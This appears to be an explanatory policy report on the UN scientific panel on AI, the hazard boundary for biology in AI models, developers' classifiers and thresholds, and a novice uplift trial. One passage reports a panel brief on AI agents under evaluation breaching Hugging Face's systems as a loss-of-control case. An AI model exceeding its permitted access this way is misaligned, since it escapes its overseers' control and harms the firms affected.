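# The UN scientific panel on AI and proposals for an international expert body on AI and biosecurity

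## Why an international body on AI and biology is being considered

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) is a group of 40 experts whom the UN General Assembly appoints to review research on AI. The Assembly created it in August 2025 along with the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and others first held in Geneva in July 2026. Both deal with AI in general, and neither is responsible for deciding which biological knowledge and abilities are too dangerous for an AI model used worldwide to have. Several groups have proposed an international expert body that could advise on that decision.

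Most biology requests to models such as ChatGPT and Claude are harmless, for example from a patient who wants to understand a blood test or a student revising for an exam. A few could help someone make a weapon. The hazard boundary separates biology that AI systems may freely teach or perform from biology that developers should restrict. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons, but it has no inspectorate and does not mention AI models. In practice, each company that builds AI models sets this boundary for its own products.

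### Medicine and weapons use the same biology

Much of biology is dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge or tools can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a post by the company behind the Claude models, gives two medical examples. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A filter that blocked every request about dangerous pathogens or toxins would have blocked both kinds of work.

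Sorting requests by purpose instead of by topic does not work well either, because the model can infer purpose only from the user's words. A vaccine developer and a weapons programme may ask much the same question, and Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research.

The *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, developed by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation, and an expert network called the AIxBio Global Forum, describes two ways AI could increase biological risk. AI could give a malicious person knowledge and troubleshooting help that they would otherwise lack, and it could make it possible to create pathogens more dangerous than any in nature. The signatories say the timeline for the second risk is uncertain, but they think creating such pathogens could be feasible within a few years if guardrails do not improve.

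These two worries lead to different restrictions. People worried about lower barriers will want to restrict help with known weapons, which few legitimate users need. Those worried about the ceiling have to look at advanced research, which is done mostly by people developing vaccines and drugs, so restricting it would hinder much more legitimate work.

A sensible boundary should also depend on uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with other sources such as the internet. A model that repeats a textbook passage provides almost no uplift, even if the passage is alarming. The cleanest way to measure uplift is a randomized trial in which some people work with a model and others work without it. Developers also rely on less direct evidence, such as scores on exam-style questions and the opinions of experts who have tried the model.

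Any body that drew the boundary in public would also create an information hazard, a risk that arises from publishing true information. A detailed list of what models must withhold, with reasons, would help developers, but it would also show malicious readers what is worth looking for.

### How developers draw the line today

On 17 July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web, run code and carry out multi-step tasks. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety document published with it, OpenAI said it would treat the product as "High" capability in biology and chemistry. OpenAI's threshold for High is that a model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. Fortune (2025) reported that no earlier OpenAI product had received this classification for biological risk.

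OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model met the threshold and was acting as a precaution. The test results were mixed. On 108 open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols, ChatGPT agent did better than OpenAI's earlier models but worse than the median score of 42% among 19 scientists with doctorates. On 350 virology troubleshooting questions, it did no better than the earlier models, though all of them beat the average human score of 40%. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tested the system externally, gave it ten very hard questions that required searching the literature. ChatGPT agent answered four, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 had averaged 1.5.

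The experts who used the model reached different conclusions. Seven specialists in biosafety and biosecurity spent three to five hours each with a version that does not refuse requests. They saw substantial potential for uplift, especially for graduate students who already had laboratory experience, but also found wrong details that could set a semi-experienced person back by months. Experts from Signature Science, a firm that works on national security and the life sciences, found no significant uplift over existing resources for designing new threats.

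The trend was the deciding factor. OpenAI argued that each recent gain might look minor alone, but that a run of small gains could carry a model over the threshold without any one release standing out. That seems a reasonable way to handle a threshold that nobody can measure exactly, but it is a judgement, and a company more willing to take risks could have seen the same scores and waited. NTI's *Risky Business*, an assessment of the release, praised the decision to classify without definitive proof and the use of outside testers, but left open whether the safeguards would prevent misuse. OpenAI has kept the category, and in August 2026 it treated new releases of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna as High in biology and chemistry.

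Anthropic uses two capability levels for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known weapons. CB-2 covers models that could substitute for scarce human expertise in making novel ones. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities.

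The CB-2 finding was based largely on manual testing by experts. Anthropic (2026) reported that Opus 5.5 struggled to produce genuinely new ideas, sometimes misrepresented the scientific literature because it relied on abstracts, and made errors that users without expertise in the area failed to notice. The CB-1 finding is less certain than it appears, since Anthropic wrote of a closely related model, Claude Mythos 5.1, that it is hard to say with full confidence whether any model passes the CB-1 threshold and that the company assigns the level conservatively.

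Outsiders have little they can use to check Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.1 falls below CB-2. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence for the finding, noted how much it depends on labour-intensive human evaluations. The newest automated CB-2 test MCNAIR knew of, an RNA design task, dated from May 2026. Expert judgment of whether a model has good scientific ideas is probably the right kind of evidence for this question, but outsiders can't rerun the evaluation.

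A capability level establishes how dangerous a model might be, but a company still has to decide which requests to restrict. Anthropic has described how it does this for Claude Fable 5. Small automated systems called classifiers check requests and answers, and when one detects restricted biology, the system passes the request to a less capable model, Claude Opus 5. Anthropic defines what counts as restricted in a written set of rules called the classifier's constitution, and engineers train the classifier on data they develop from those rules.

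At launch, Anthropic blocked almost all biology requests to Fable 5, accepting that it would turn away many legitimate users, because the alternative was to delay the whole model for weeks or months. It loosened the restrictions on 7 August 2026, after rewriting the rules to allow benign uses, taking comments from internal and external experts, and retraining the classifier. In Anthropic's own tests, the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Fable 5 now answers everyday health questions and helps with much clinical work, but virology, toxicology and molecular design remain blocked, so Anthropic says the model is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. As a safety margin, the company also blocks some requests that are very likely harmless.

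The boundary differs even between products of the same company. Opus 5.5 has the wider safeguards, which restrict dual-use research as well as help with known weapons. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which Anthropic released the same month, has only the narrower ones, because the company judges it well below Opus 5.5 at the kind of work that novel weapons require. A virologist whose request Opus 5.5 declines may therefore get an answer from the cheaper model. This is consistent if the aim is to limit uplift, since a weaker answer adds less. But because the boundary depends on the model as well as the question, nobody can write it down as a list of forbidden topics.

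Anthropic also decides who may use its model for restricted biological research. Organisations whose biological research is impeded by the Opus 5.5 safeguards can apply to the company's Life Sciences Verification Program, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). A university laboratory in Nairobi or Jakarta would have to ask a private company in San Francisco for permission to use the model for restricted virology research.

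When AI companies decide which biology requests to block, they are trading medical progress against the risk of a catastrophe that would not stay inside one country, yet they answer to their own boards and to national law. They have a commercial reason to block less, since every wrongly refused biologist is a lost customer, and a commercial reason to block more, since a disaster could ruin them. Those pressures would balance at the point the rest of the world would choose only by coincidence. There is still a decent case for leaving things as they are, because a committee of governments could not tune a classifier, while developers know their models, can hire specialists and can revise a boundary within weeks, as Anthropic did.

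### Four jobs that proposals tend to mix

Calls for "governance" of AI and biology are common. The signatories of the NTI statement, among them scientists from China, India, Nigeria and the United States and one Anthropic employee, ask governments, industry and others to develop governance mechanisms, without naming an institution. What such an institution would do all day is less clear, because the word covers at least four kinds of work:

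- Assessing the science. Experts review existing research and report what it supports. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, did this for general-purpose AI, with contributions from over 100 experts.
- Drawing the boundary. Someone decides what models should withhold, and from whom. Anthropic's rewriting of its classifier's rules in August 2026 is an example.
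- Testing models. Specialists find out what a particular system can do, often before release. Two SecureBio virologists, for instance, spent about ten hours trying out ChatGPT agent on high-risk questions.
- Enforcing rules. An authority checks compliance and can penalise a breach. Opus 5.5 includes watermarking that Anthropic designed to comply with the EU's AI Act, a law under which regulators can fine companies.

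The jobs need different people and powers. Assessment requires wide reading and independence, and its results can usually be public. Testing requires access to models, sometimes in versions without safeguards, and some of the findings have to stay secret. Enforcement needs a legal mandate, which only governments can give. Drawing the boundary requires a judgment about values as well as scientific evidence. Evidence might show how much a model helps a novice and how much time it saves vaccine researchers, but virologists who agree on those facts could still disagree about how much of the risk to accept for the sake of the benefit.

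A proposal that promises one body for all four should therefore raise some suspicion. It would also be a mistake to dismiss an assessment-only body for having no enforcement power. A company or regulator drawing a boundary could use a trustworthy assessment, and at the moment companies largely make their own assessments.

### Expertise, legitimacy and speed

Whichever job a body takes on, it matters who sits on it, who accepts it, and how long it takes to answer.

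Biological expertise is measured here by how many members have trained or worked in fields such as microbiology, virology, public health or biosecurity. Distinction in computer science does not count. An AI researcher can report that a model scored 40% on a virology test, but it takes laboratory experience to judge whether the questions it missed are the ones that would stop a novice.

An expert body's legitimacy depends on who appointed its members and who accepts its findings. Governments may appoint a body and then ignore it, or a private group may earn wide trust without any mandate. For the *International AI Safety Report*, 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of an advisory panel, while the experts who wrote the report had full discretion over its content. This gave governments a stake in the report but no veto over its text.

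How quickly an expert body needs to publish an answer depends on the question. General findings about uplift may hold for a year or so, but decisions about particular models become outdated quickly. Between July and early October 2026, Anthropic alone released Opus 5, Fable 5.1 (with Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards for approved users), Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and it made a biological determination for each. A body that published once a year might not answer a question about the first of these until all the others were in use.

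The developers do well on speed and fairly well on expertise, since they can pay virologists and act on their advice. They are weak on legitimacy, because no government nominated the people who wrote the classifier's rules and users abroad have no say in them beyond sending feedback. An international body appointed by governments would start with more legitimacy but less expertise and speed, so it would have to recruit biologists and find ways to work quickly.

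## The UN Panel: creation, members and rules

The Panel began as a recommendation from the High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a temporary group that UN Secretary-General António Guterres set up in October 2023 to study how countries could cooperate on governing AI. Most countries had little say in AI governance at the time. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), a commentary on the Panel's work, cites a UN figure of 118 countries that had taken part in no influential international process on the subject. The advisory body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), recommended an independent scientific panel and a policy dialogue.

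On 22 September 2024 the General Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future, a broad agreement on international cooperation, along with an annex called the Global Digital Compact. In the Compact, governments decided to create both the Panel and the Global Dialogue but left the working details to later negotiations, led by diplomats from Spain and Costa Rica.

The negotiations lasted until the following August, and the limits on military subjects became stricter. A June 2025 draft of the UN General Assembly's *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), the resolution that would set up the Panel and the Dialogue, mentioned the non-military domain only when describing the Compact. The 17 July draft limited the activities of both bodies to that domain, and the final text kept that wording.

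The Assembly adopted the text as resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025 without a vote, according to UN General Assembly records. The United States did not request a vote, although at the same meeting, the UN reported, it cast the only vote against a resolution on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. It requested a vote six months later, when the Assembly came to appoint the Panel's members.

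### What resolution 79/325 requires

Under the final UN General Assembly text, the Panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms "in their personal capacity", so they do not represent their governments. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and no UN employee may serve. The members elect two co-chairs, of whom one must come from a developing country and the other from a developed one. They may also elect as many as three vice-chairs.

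The Secretary-General runs an open call with published criteria, then recommends a list of 40 people for the Assembly to appoint. He must consider expertise in "artificial intelligence and related fields" as well as an interdisciplinary perspective, geography and gender. Governments may nominate candidates, but he is only required to give their nominations "due consideration".

Candidates must disclose every financial, professional or personal conflict of interest, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. The Assembly required donors' voluntary contributions to be public, but not these disclosures. It also did not specify what should happen when a member has a conflict. A member who works for an AI company must declare the job, but the resolution does not require that person to sit out discussions of the company's models.

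The Panel's main product is an annual report that synthesises and analyses existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. It may also issue thematic briefs, short papers on single subjects, whenever it thinks them necessary. The resolution gives it no mandate to run experiments or test models, so it has only the first of the four jobs that proposals for AI and biology tend to mix, which is assessing the science.

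The Panel's annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". In biology, the Panel could report that novices in a trial did better with a model than without one, or that a developer's filter missed some share of dangerous requests. It could also compare the likely effects of two rules, but it could not tell governments or companies which one to adopt. This distinction is hard to keep in practice because some findings make the writers' preferences fairly clear. For example, the first report's central warning, that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities, is formally a finding, but few ministers will read it as neutral.

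Governments can respond to the Panel's work when its co-chairs update the Assembly, which they may do up to twice a year, and when the Panel presents its annual report at the Global Dialogue. Governments do not review drafts or approve the text in either setting.

The resolution contains no rules of procedure. It does not specify how the Panel should settle disagreements among its members, who should check drafts, or how many members must support a finding. When the Assembly appointed the members, the United Kingdom's representative urged them to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to publish what they agreed. The question is pressing in biology, where experts who examined the same ChatGPT model in 2025 disagreed about whether it gave any significant uplift. Without an agreed way to report such disagreements, the Panel could leave them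 out of its reports or let them block findings.

### Appointing the members

The call for candidates opened on 25 September 2025 and closed on 31 October. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the 40 seats, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. Three UN bodies reviewed the applications: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and UNESCO, the agency for education, science and culture. Guterres announced his 40 nominees on 4 February 2026, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*, and the Assembly voted on them eight days later.

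The vote was 117 in favour and two against, with the United States and Paraguay opposed and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 of the Assembly's 193 members did not vote. AP (2026) reported that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia, China and many developing countries. The panel members' terms run from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029.

The United States, which had asked for the recorded vote, opposed the list. Its representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the UN (2026), and said the organisation should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. AP also quoted her as saying that the US would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and that the selection of members had not been transparent.

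The overreach objection is weak against the Panel itself, because governments cede no authority to it and its reports are not binding. The objection is stronger against the arrangement as a whole. The Assembly also told the co-chairs of the second Global Dialogue to seek "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance, based partly on earlier Dialogues, where the Panel presents its findings. A government that wants no international rules on AI therefore has some reason to object to the Panel as a first step towards them.

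The worry about authoritarian influence is harder to assess. The Panel's 40 members include two from China, one from Russia and one from Iran, but the Iranian member, Hoda Heidari, is an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States. Eight of the 40 published biographies list a current post at an American university. Only two members are listed as American, the computer scientist Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota and the linguist Martha Palmer of the University of Colorado. Because the nationality limit doesn't cover where members work, American institutions have more influence on the Panel than the official list of nationalities suggests.

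The US had a point about the selection process. The UN published its criteria in advance and named the three bodies that reviewed the applications. But its FAQ does not explain how reviewers weighed outstanding expertise against geography or gender when the two conflicted, as they must have many times in cutting 2,600 names to 40. The Group of 77 (2026), the main negotiating bloc of developing countries, supported the list but also asked, in a statement delivered by Uruguay, for transparent, merit-based selection along with regional and academic diversity.

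Ukraine objected to only one member, Andrei Neznamov, whom Russia nominated. He is a managing director at Sberbank, a state-owned Russian bank, and chairs Russia's commission on AI ethics. Ukraine's representative said his links to Russian institutions raised serious concerns about a conflict of interest. Ukraine supported creating the Panel but abstained because the Assembly voted on all 40 names together. Mexico said it regretted that the US had forced a vote on the list as a whole.

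The Panel can work despite American opposition, which matters mostly because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American companies, and the US government is best placed to make them act on a finding or hand over evidence. The administration has not softened its position since February. At a Security Council meeting in September 2026, the American representative firmly rejected global governance of AI and the transfer of responsibility to international organisations, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026), a report in the Russian technology press.

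### The first year of work

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026 and elected Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa of the Philippines as co-chairs. Bengio is a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. Ressa is a journalist who co-founded the news site Rappler and shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. The Panel first met in person in Madrid in April.

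The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first annual report, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026, less than four months after its first meeting, and presented it in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The report covers seven domains, from AI science and economic effects to security, human rights and child safety. The next report is due for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

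On 21 September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first thematic brief, about a breach of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating. According to its announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Panel released the brief as an "advance unedited version" so that it would be available while world leaders were in New York. The breach had happened that summer, so the Panel assessed it within weeks. That is quick for 40 people with other jobs, and it suggests that an urgent biological question would not have to wait for the next annual report. However, briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual report.

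Under resolution 79/325, the Assembly may use a review of the Global Digital Compact to decide whether to continue the Panel's terms of reference. The review is due in 2027, well before the Panel members' terms end. The UN describes the Panel as a standing mechanism, but its long-term existence depends on that decision.

Governments already disagree about the Panel. In November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development matters, voted 79 to 57 for a Russian draft resolution on supporting the Panel and the Dialogue. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft, and Brazil, India and China voted for it, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). The Russian reports give 42 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026)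 gives 47, but it reports the same number for a trade vote in the same committee and may have confused the two.

The opponents of the Russian draft were not objecting to the Panel's work, although the draft's title makes it sound like a vote on the Panel. Russia's deputy UN ambassador said the resistance centred on passages about sharing technology and preventing a few companies and states from monopolising AI. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft tried to influence another UN digital process before governments had discussed the substance. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. Many of these governments had voted for the Panel's members in February. Mexico voted for the Russian draft but asked others to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given. The full Assembly was due to take up the text in December.

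If this pattern continues, Russia's supporters and Western governments could clash over development and technology transfer at the 2027 review, and the dispute could affect the Panel's future. In February, only two countries had voted against the Panel's members.

### Secretariat and money

The secretariat organises the Panel's work and gives it administrative support. In resolution 79/325 the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to provide the secretariat "within existing resources and mandates", which means without a new budget. Amandeep Gill, the Secretary-General's envoy for digital and emerging technologies, and his office coordinate the secretariat, which includes staff from the ITU and UNESCO. According to the Panel's FAQ, the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and the UN does not review or approve the findings.

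Governments had tried to keep any single UN office from running the Panel. Tony Oweke, a research fellow who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that UN agencies compete for shrinking donor funds, and that some lobby governments to strengthen their own mandates at the expense of others. Member states therefore did not want the digital office alone to run the secretariat, and asked for support from the UN agencies that work on AI as a group. The digital office ended up coordinating the group anyway. It also helped review the applications, which gave it a lot of influence over the Panel.

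Other money comes from voluntary contributions. According to Fudan University, the Panel's first report names four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation founded by eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. The list does not include any AI company, the United States or China. Spain also co-led the negotiations on the resolution and offered to host the Panel's first in-person meeting.

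Fudan's commentary points out that rich countries and a few foundations still pay for many international bodies meant to serve developing countries. Donors could in theory influence which subjects get a thematic brief by paying for some and not others. Publishing the contributions makes such influence easier to spot but does not prevent it.

### The dispute over independence

In the 2025 negotiations, governments disagreed about whether they should have a formal link to the Panel. Oweke writes that developing countries wanted a larger role in nominating experts and a light link through which governments could give guidance on administration and governance. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence, and they mostly prevailed. Governments appoint the members on the Secretary-General's recommendation but have no say over the text of the Panel's reports.

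There were good reasons both for and against giving governments a formal role. Governments are more likely to act on an assessment if they helped choose its questions and could object to its wording. Many developing countries had been left out of earlier AI processes, and a panel independent of all governments might still reflect the priorities of the rich countries where most AI research takes place. But governments with a formal role can delay a report or soften a finding that embarrasses them. Governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate reports, and Oweke notes that approval has become harder as climate change has become more political.

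The arrangement that emerged has a clear advantage for biology. If the Panel found that models from a particular country gave dangerous help to novices, that country's government could not remove the finding from the report. But no government has committed itself to anything in the report, so the same government could ignore the finding with few consequences.

Nearly everyone in the negotiations agreed that the Panel should be independent of the technology industry. Oweke doubts that it is, because four of the 40 members work mainly for big American technology firms. According to the Panel's website, they are Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, who leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya; Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind; Maximilian Nickel of Meta; and Silvio Savarese, the chief scientist of Salesforce. Google and Meta build general-purpose models, so a finding about biological safeguards could affect their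 business directly.

Four members cannot impose a conclusion on a panel of 40, and these four know things about how companies build and test models that most professors do not. None of the biographies lists a post at OpenAI or Anthropic, the two companies whose biological safeguards are best documented. It would be reasonable to want both more members with industry knowledge and stricter rules on when they should step aside. The resolution provides for disclosure but leaves members to decide when to step aside.

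The Panel's sources probably threaten its independence more than its membership does. Oweke argues that industry funds so much AI research that the field leans towards commercial applications and away from the effects on society. Because the Panel can only synthesise existing research, its work reflects the same imbalance. The problem is acute for biology, where much of the evidence on what the newest models can do comes from the developers' own tests. However independent the Panel's 40 scientists are, they cannot synthesise results that companies do not publish.

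### How many members know biology

The 40 short biographies in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* can be used to roughly count the members with biological expertise. A strict count includes only members whose biographies mention training or a career in biology, medicine, public health or biosecurity. A looser count adds those who apply AI to health or biological data. Neither count includes members whose biographies use words such as "science" or "safety" but don't mention living things or health.

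The strict count includes one member, Bilal Mateen of Pakistan. He trained as a physician and is now chief AI officer at PATH, a global health organisation. He previously led more than $250 million worth of research and implementation in digital health and AI.

The looser count adds two people, for a total of three. Joëlle Barral leads AI research and healthcare innovation at Google DeepMind, though her stated expertise is in imaging and robotics. Lior Rokach of Ben-Gurion University in Israel studies machine learning for cybersecurity, healthcare and bioinformatics (the use of computers to analyse biological data).

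Several members nearly qualify. Carlos Coello Coello of Mexico works on "bio-inspired" methods, but these are optimisation algorithms that borrow ideas from nature. Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal runs a Princeton laboratory on AI and the natural sciences, and Vipin Kumar works on AI for scientific discovery. Either may have worked on biological problems, but their biographies do not mention any. Counting both would bring the total to five.

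No member's biography mentions microbiology, virology, epidemiology or biosecurity. The biographies are only two or three sentences long, so a member might have relevant experience that did not fit. Bengio, for example, led the *International AI Safety Report*, which covers biological misuse among other risks. The true figure could therefore be a little higher, but people don't usually leave a career in virology out of a biography.

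A physician who has run large health projects is well placed to judge what patients and clinics would lose under a stricter hazard boundary. Judging whether a model's laboratory advice would help someone grow a dangerous pathogen takes different experience, and going by the published evidence, nobody on the Panel has it. Industry ties make the problem worse, because Barral, one of only three members with any link to health or biology, is also one of the four with jobs at American technology firms. If she stepped aside from a discussion of Google's models, only two members with such a link would remain.

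The shortage follows from how the Assembly designed the Panel. The Assembly asked for experts in AI and related fields. According to CADE's *Launch of open call for Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, the call for candidates named core AI fields such as machine learning, applied fields such as health and climate, and interdisciplinary fields such as ethics and risk assessment. Virologists may well have concluded that the call was not meant for them. The selectors also had seven domains to cover, from farming to child safety, and no obvious reason to reserve seats for specialists in one kind of misuse.

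The Panel can make up some of the shortage by setting up working groups and consulting outside experts "informally". For example, it could ask virologists and biosecurity specialists to help with a brief on biological risk. Under the resolution, those specialists would have no vote and no formal responsibility for the text. The duty to disclose conflicts of interest applies only to candidates and members, so a consultant with a contract from an AI company could advise the Panel without declaring the contract, unless the Panel made its own rule.

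Biologists could join as full members in February 2029, when the current terms end. They could join earlier only if the Assembly changed the rules in the 2027 review or filled a vacancy, but the resolution has no procedure for replacing a member who leaves.

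## What the Panel has said about biological risk, and what its mandate leaves out

The *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), the Panel's first report, is 46 pages long without its references and contains four sentences about the misuse of biology. Two mention it in passing, one in the executive summary and one in a box about cyberattacks. A third describes it as a gap in the evidence, and the fourth excludes military cases from the Panel's work.

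### Every mention of biology

In the executive summary, the Panel wrote that the gap between rapidly improving AI and effective ways of managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". For example, it said that AI could help novices outside government do harm in fraud, social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information), cybersecurity, disinformation, biotechnology and financial manipulation. The list does not indicate how enormously these harms differ in scale. Criminals already use AI for fraud, and the damage is usually limited to the victims. Nobody has yet used AI to start a pandemic, but a pandemic could kill millions of people.

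In a sentence about "physical security" in the cyber box, the Panel wrote that advanced models could help private actors spread "biological or other threats". The sentence cites a 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, so readers would have to look there for the original studies.

The Panel's longest passage on biological risk is in section 4.1, which lists seven areas where the Panel cannot yet draw confident conclusions. One is the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies by non-State actors (people or groups not acting for a government). The Panel wrote that studies show AI "progressively lowering the expertise threshold" for making and using bioengineered agents, but that the actual extent of the risk, and the conditions under which it could lead to a deliberate pandemic, "remain poorly understood". Like most entries in the list, this one has no references,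 so readers can't check which studies the Panel meant. The entry's title includes chemical technologies, but its text covers only bioengineered agents.

The Panel wrote more about the benefits of AI in biology and medicine. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, has produced more than 200 million structures, which over 3 million researchers use. The Panel credits it with speeding up drug design, vaccine development and research on antibiotic resistance. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness.

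The Panel also cites an estimate that one in four chatbot conversations is about health or wellness. It uses the figure to warn that people rely on chatbots for diagnoses, but the figure also gives an idea of how many ordinary users a crude filter on biology could affect. The Panel did not estimate how much legitimate use a stricter hazard boundary would block. AlphaFold is little help with that question because it is a specialised tool that limits on chatbot answers would not cover.

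The other mentions are minor. The Panel expects AI to converge with biotechnology and quantum computing in the long term. It mentions smallpox once, as an example of a word that machine translation into Tigrinya had mistranslated as syphilis.

### Why cyberattacks got more space

The cyber box takes up most of two pages and mainly covers AI models that find flaws in software, such as Anthropic's Mythos. One model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another flaw, in widely used video software, was 16 years old and was in code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. On CyberGym, a test in which AI systems try to reproduce known flaws, the best models' success rate rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in a year.

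One reason for the difference is that cyber findings are much easier to verify and publish. When a model finds a software flaw, the software's owner can confirm it, fix it and then release the details. Nobody can safely confirm that a model's advice would have helped someone make a dangerous pathogen, and there is no equivalent of a software patch to release before publishing. Developers therefore rely on indirect evidence and keep some results secret.

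But a lack of published evidence can't be the whole explanation. The Panel relied partly on Anthropic's own announcement and a post by Mozilla for its cyber box, and similar company material existed for biology. OpenAI had published its tests of ChatGPT agent a year earlier, including outside experts' conflicting views about uplift. The Panel could have summarised those tests with a warning about who ran them.

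The way the Panel worked probably mattered more. According to a United Nations transcript of the launch press conference, co-chair Maria Ressa said the members wrote the report in about a month and a half. She said the most contested findings needed "the most evidence and the most negotiation", and called the result the floor of the members' concern rather than the ceiling. The National reported that the Panel required broad scientific consensus before it included a finding. Experts disagree about biological uplift, and 40 people, none of whom lists a background in virology or biosecurity, would have had trouble settling the matter in six weeks. The co-chairs don't seem to have thought it unimportant, since Bengio told the same press conference that companies were worried about "bio-risks".

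Still, the Panel could have reported the disagreement about the size of the risk without resolving it. It did this well for economics, where forecasts differ even more. It reported an estimate that AI will add less than 1% to productivity over ten years, forecasts of 5% to 7% more economic output, and a scenario in which output grows tenfold while wages fall sharply. It also cited a survey of economists, AI researchers and forecasters. A government reading that passage can see who disagrees and roughly by how much. The Panel could have covered biological uplift the same way in half a page.

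### The laboratory trial with novices

The best single test of the Panel's "poorly understood" verdict is a randomized trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five practical tasks that together modeled a virology workflow. One group could use large language models, and the other had only the internet. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the trial was investigator-blinded, which reduces the risk that the researchers' expectations affected the results.

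The study mainly measured how many people in each group completed the whole workflow. Only 5.2% of those with AI (about four people) and 6.6% of those without (about five) did so, a difference too small to be meaningful. Hong and colleagues also found no statistically significant difference on any single task, although the AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five.

They then combined the data from all the tasks in a statistical model. Its best estimate was that novices using AI were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI making novices about a quarter less likely to succeed or more than two and a half times as likely. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result. They also found signs that people with AI got further through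 the steps of each task, even when they did not finish.

The trial's finding that AI did not help novices complete the workflow offers little reassurance, because so few people finished in either group that a trial of this size would probably have missed even a doubling of the completion rate. Quoting the 1.4 without its interval would make the result seem more alarming than the evidence supports. More than nine in ten people failed with or without AI, and I expect that finding to last. It suggests that a lack of practical skill was holding them back more than a lack of information.

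 The trial also has little bearing on people with more training, whom OpenAI's outside experts thought ChatGPT agent would help most.

This trial supports only part of the Panel's sentence. "Poorly understood" fairly describes an interval that runs from harm to a large benefit. The claim that studies show AI "progressively" lowering the expertise needed is harder to support. Hong and colleagues compared one generation of models with the internet, so they could not show a trend, and OpenAI's mixed test scores for ChatGPT agent don't settle whether there is one. The trial came out about five months before the Panel's report but is not among the report's 386 references.

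The trial's models were already about a year old when the Panel reported, and no laboratory trial with models released in 2026 appears to have followed. The Panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. Their ability to help people with hands-on laboratory work may well improve more slowly than their programming ability, but nobody has measured this. Most of the newer evidence comes from developers, including the expert testing that Anthropic used to classify Opus 5.5.

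This is an example of what the Panel calls the evidence dilemma. Governments need evidence before they act, but by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. Laboratory trials are especially slow because researchers have to recruit and train participants, and cells take time to grow. About six months passed between the end of this trial and its publication. A body advising on the hazard boundary would have to either run such trials continuously or accept weaker evidence that arrives sooner.

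### General findings that apply to biology

Several of the Panel's findings about AI in general are more directly relevant to the hazard boundary than its statements about biology. The most relevant finding is that companies themselves set the thresholds at which they restrict their models, with no standard evaluation and no outside verification. OpenAI's High category and Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 levels are such thresholds.

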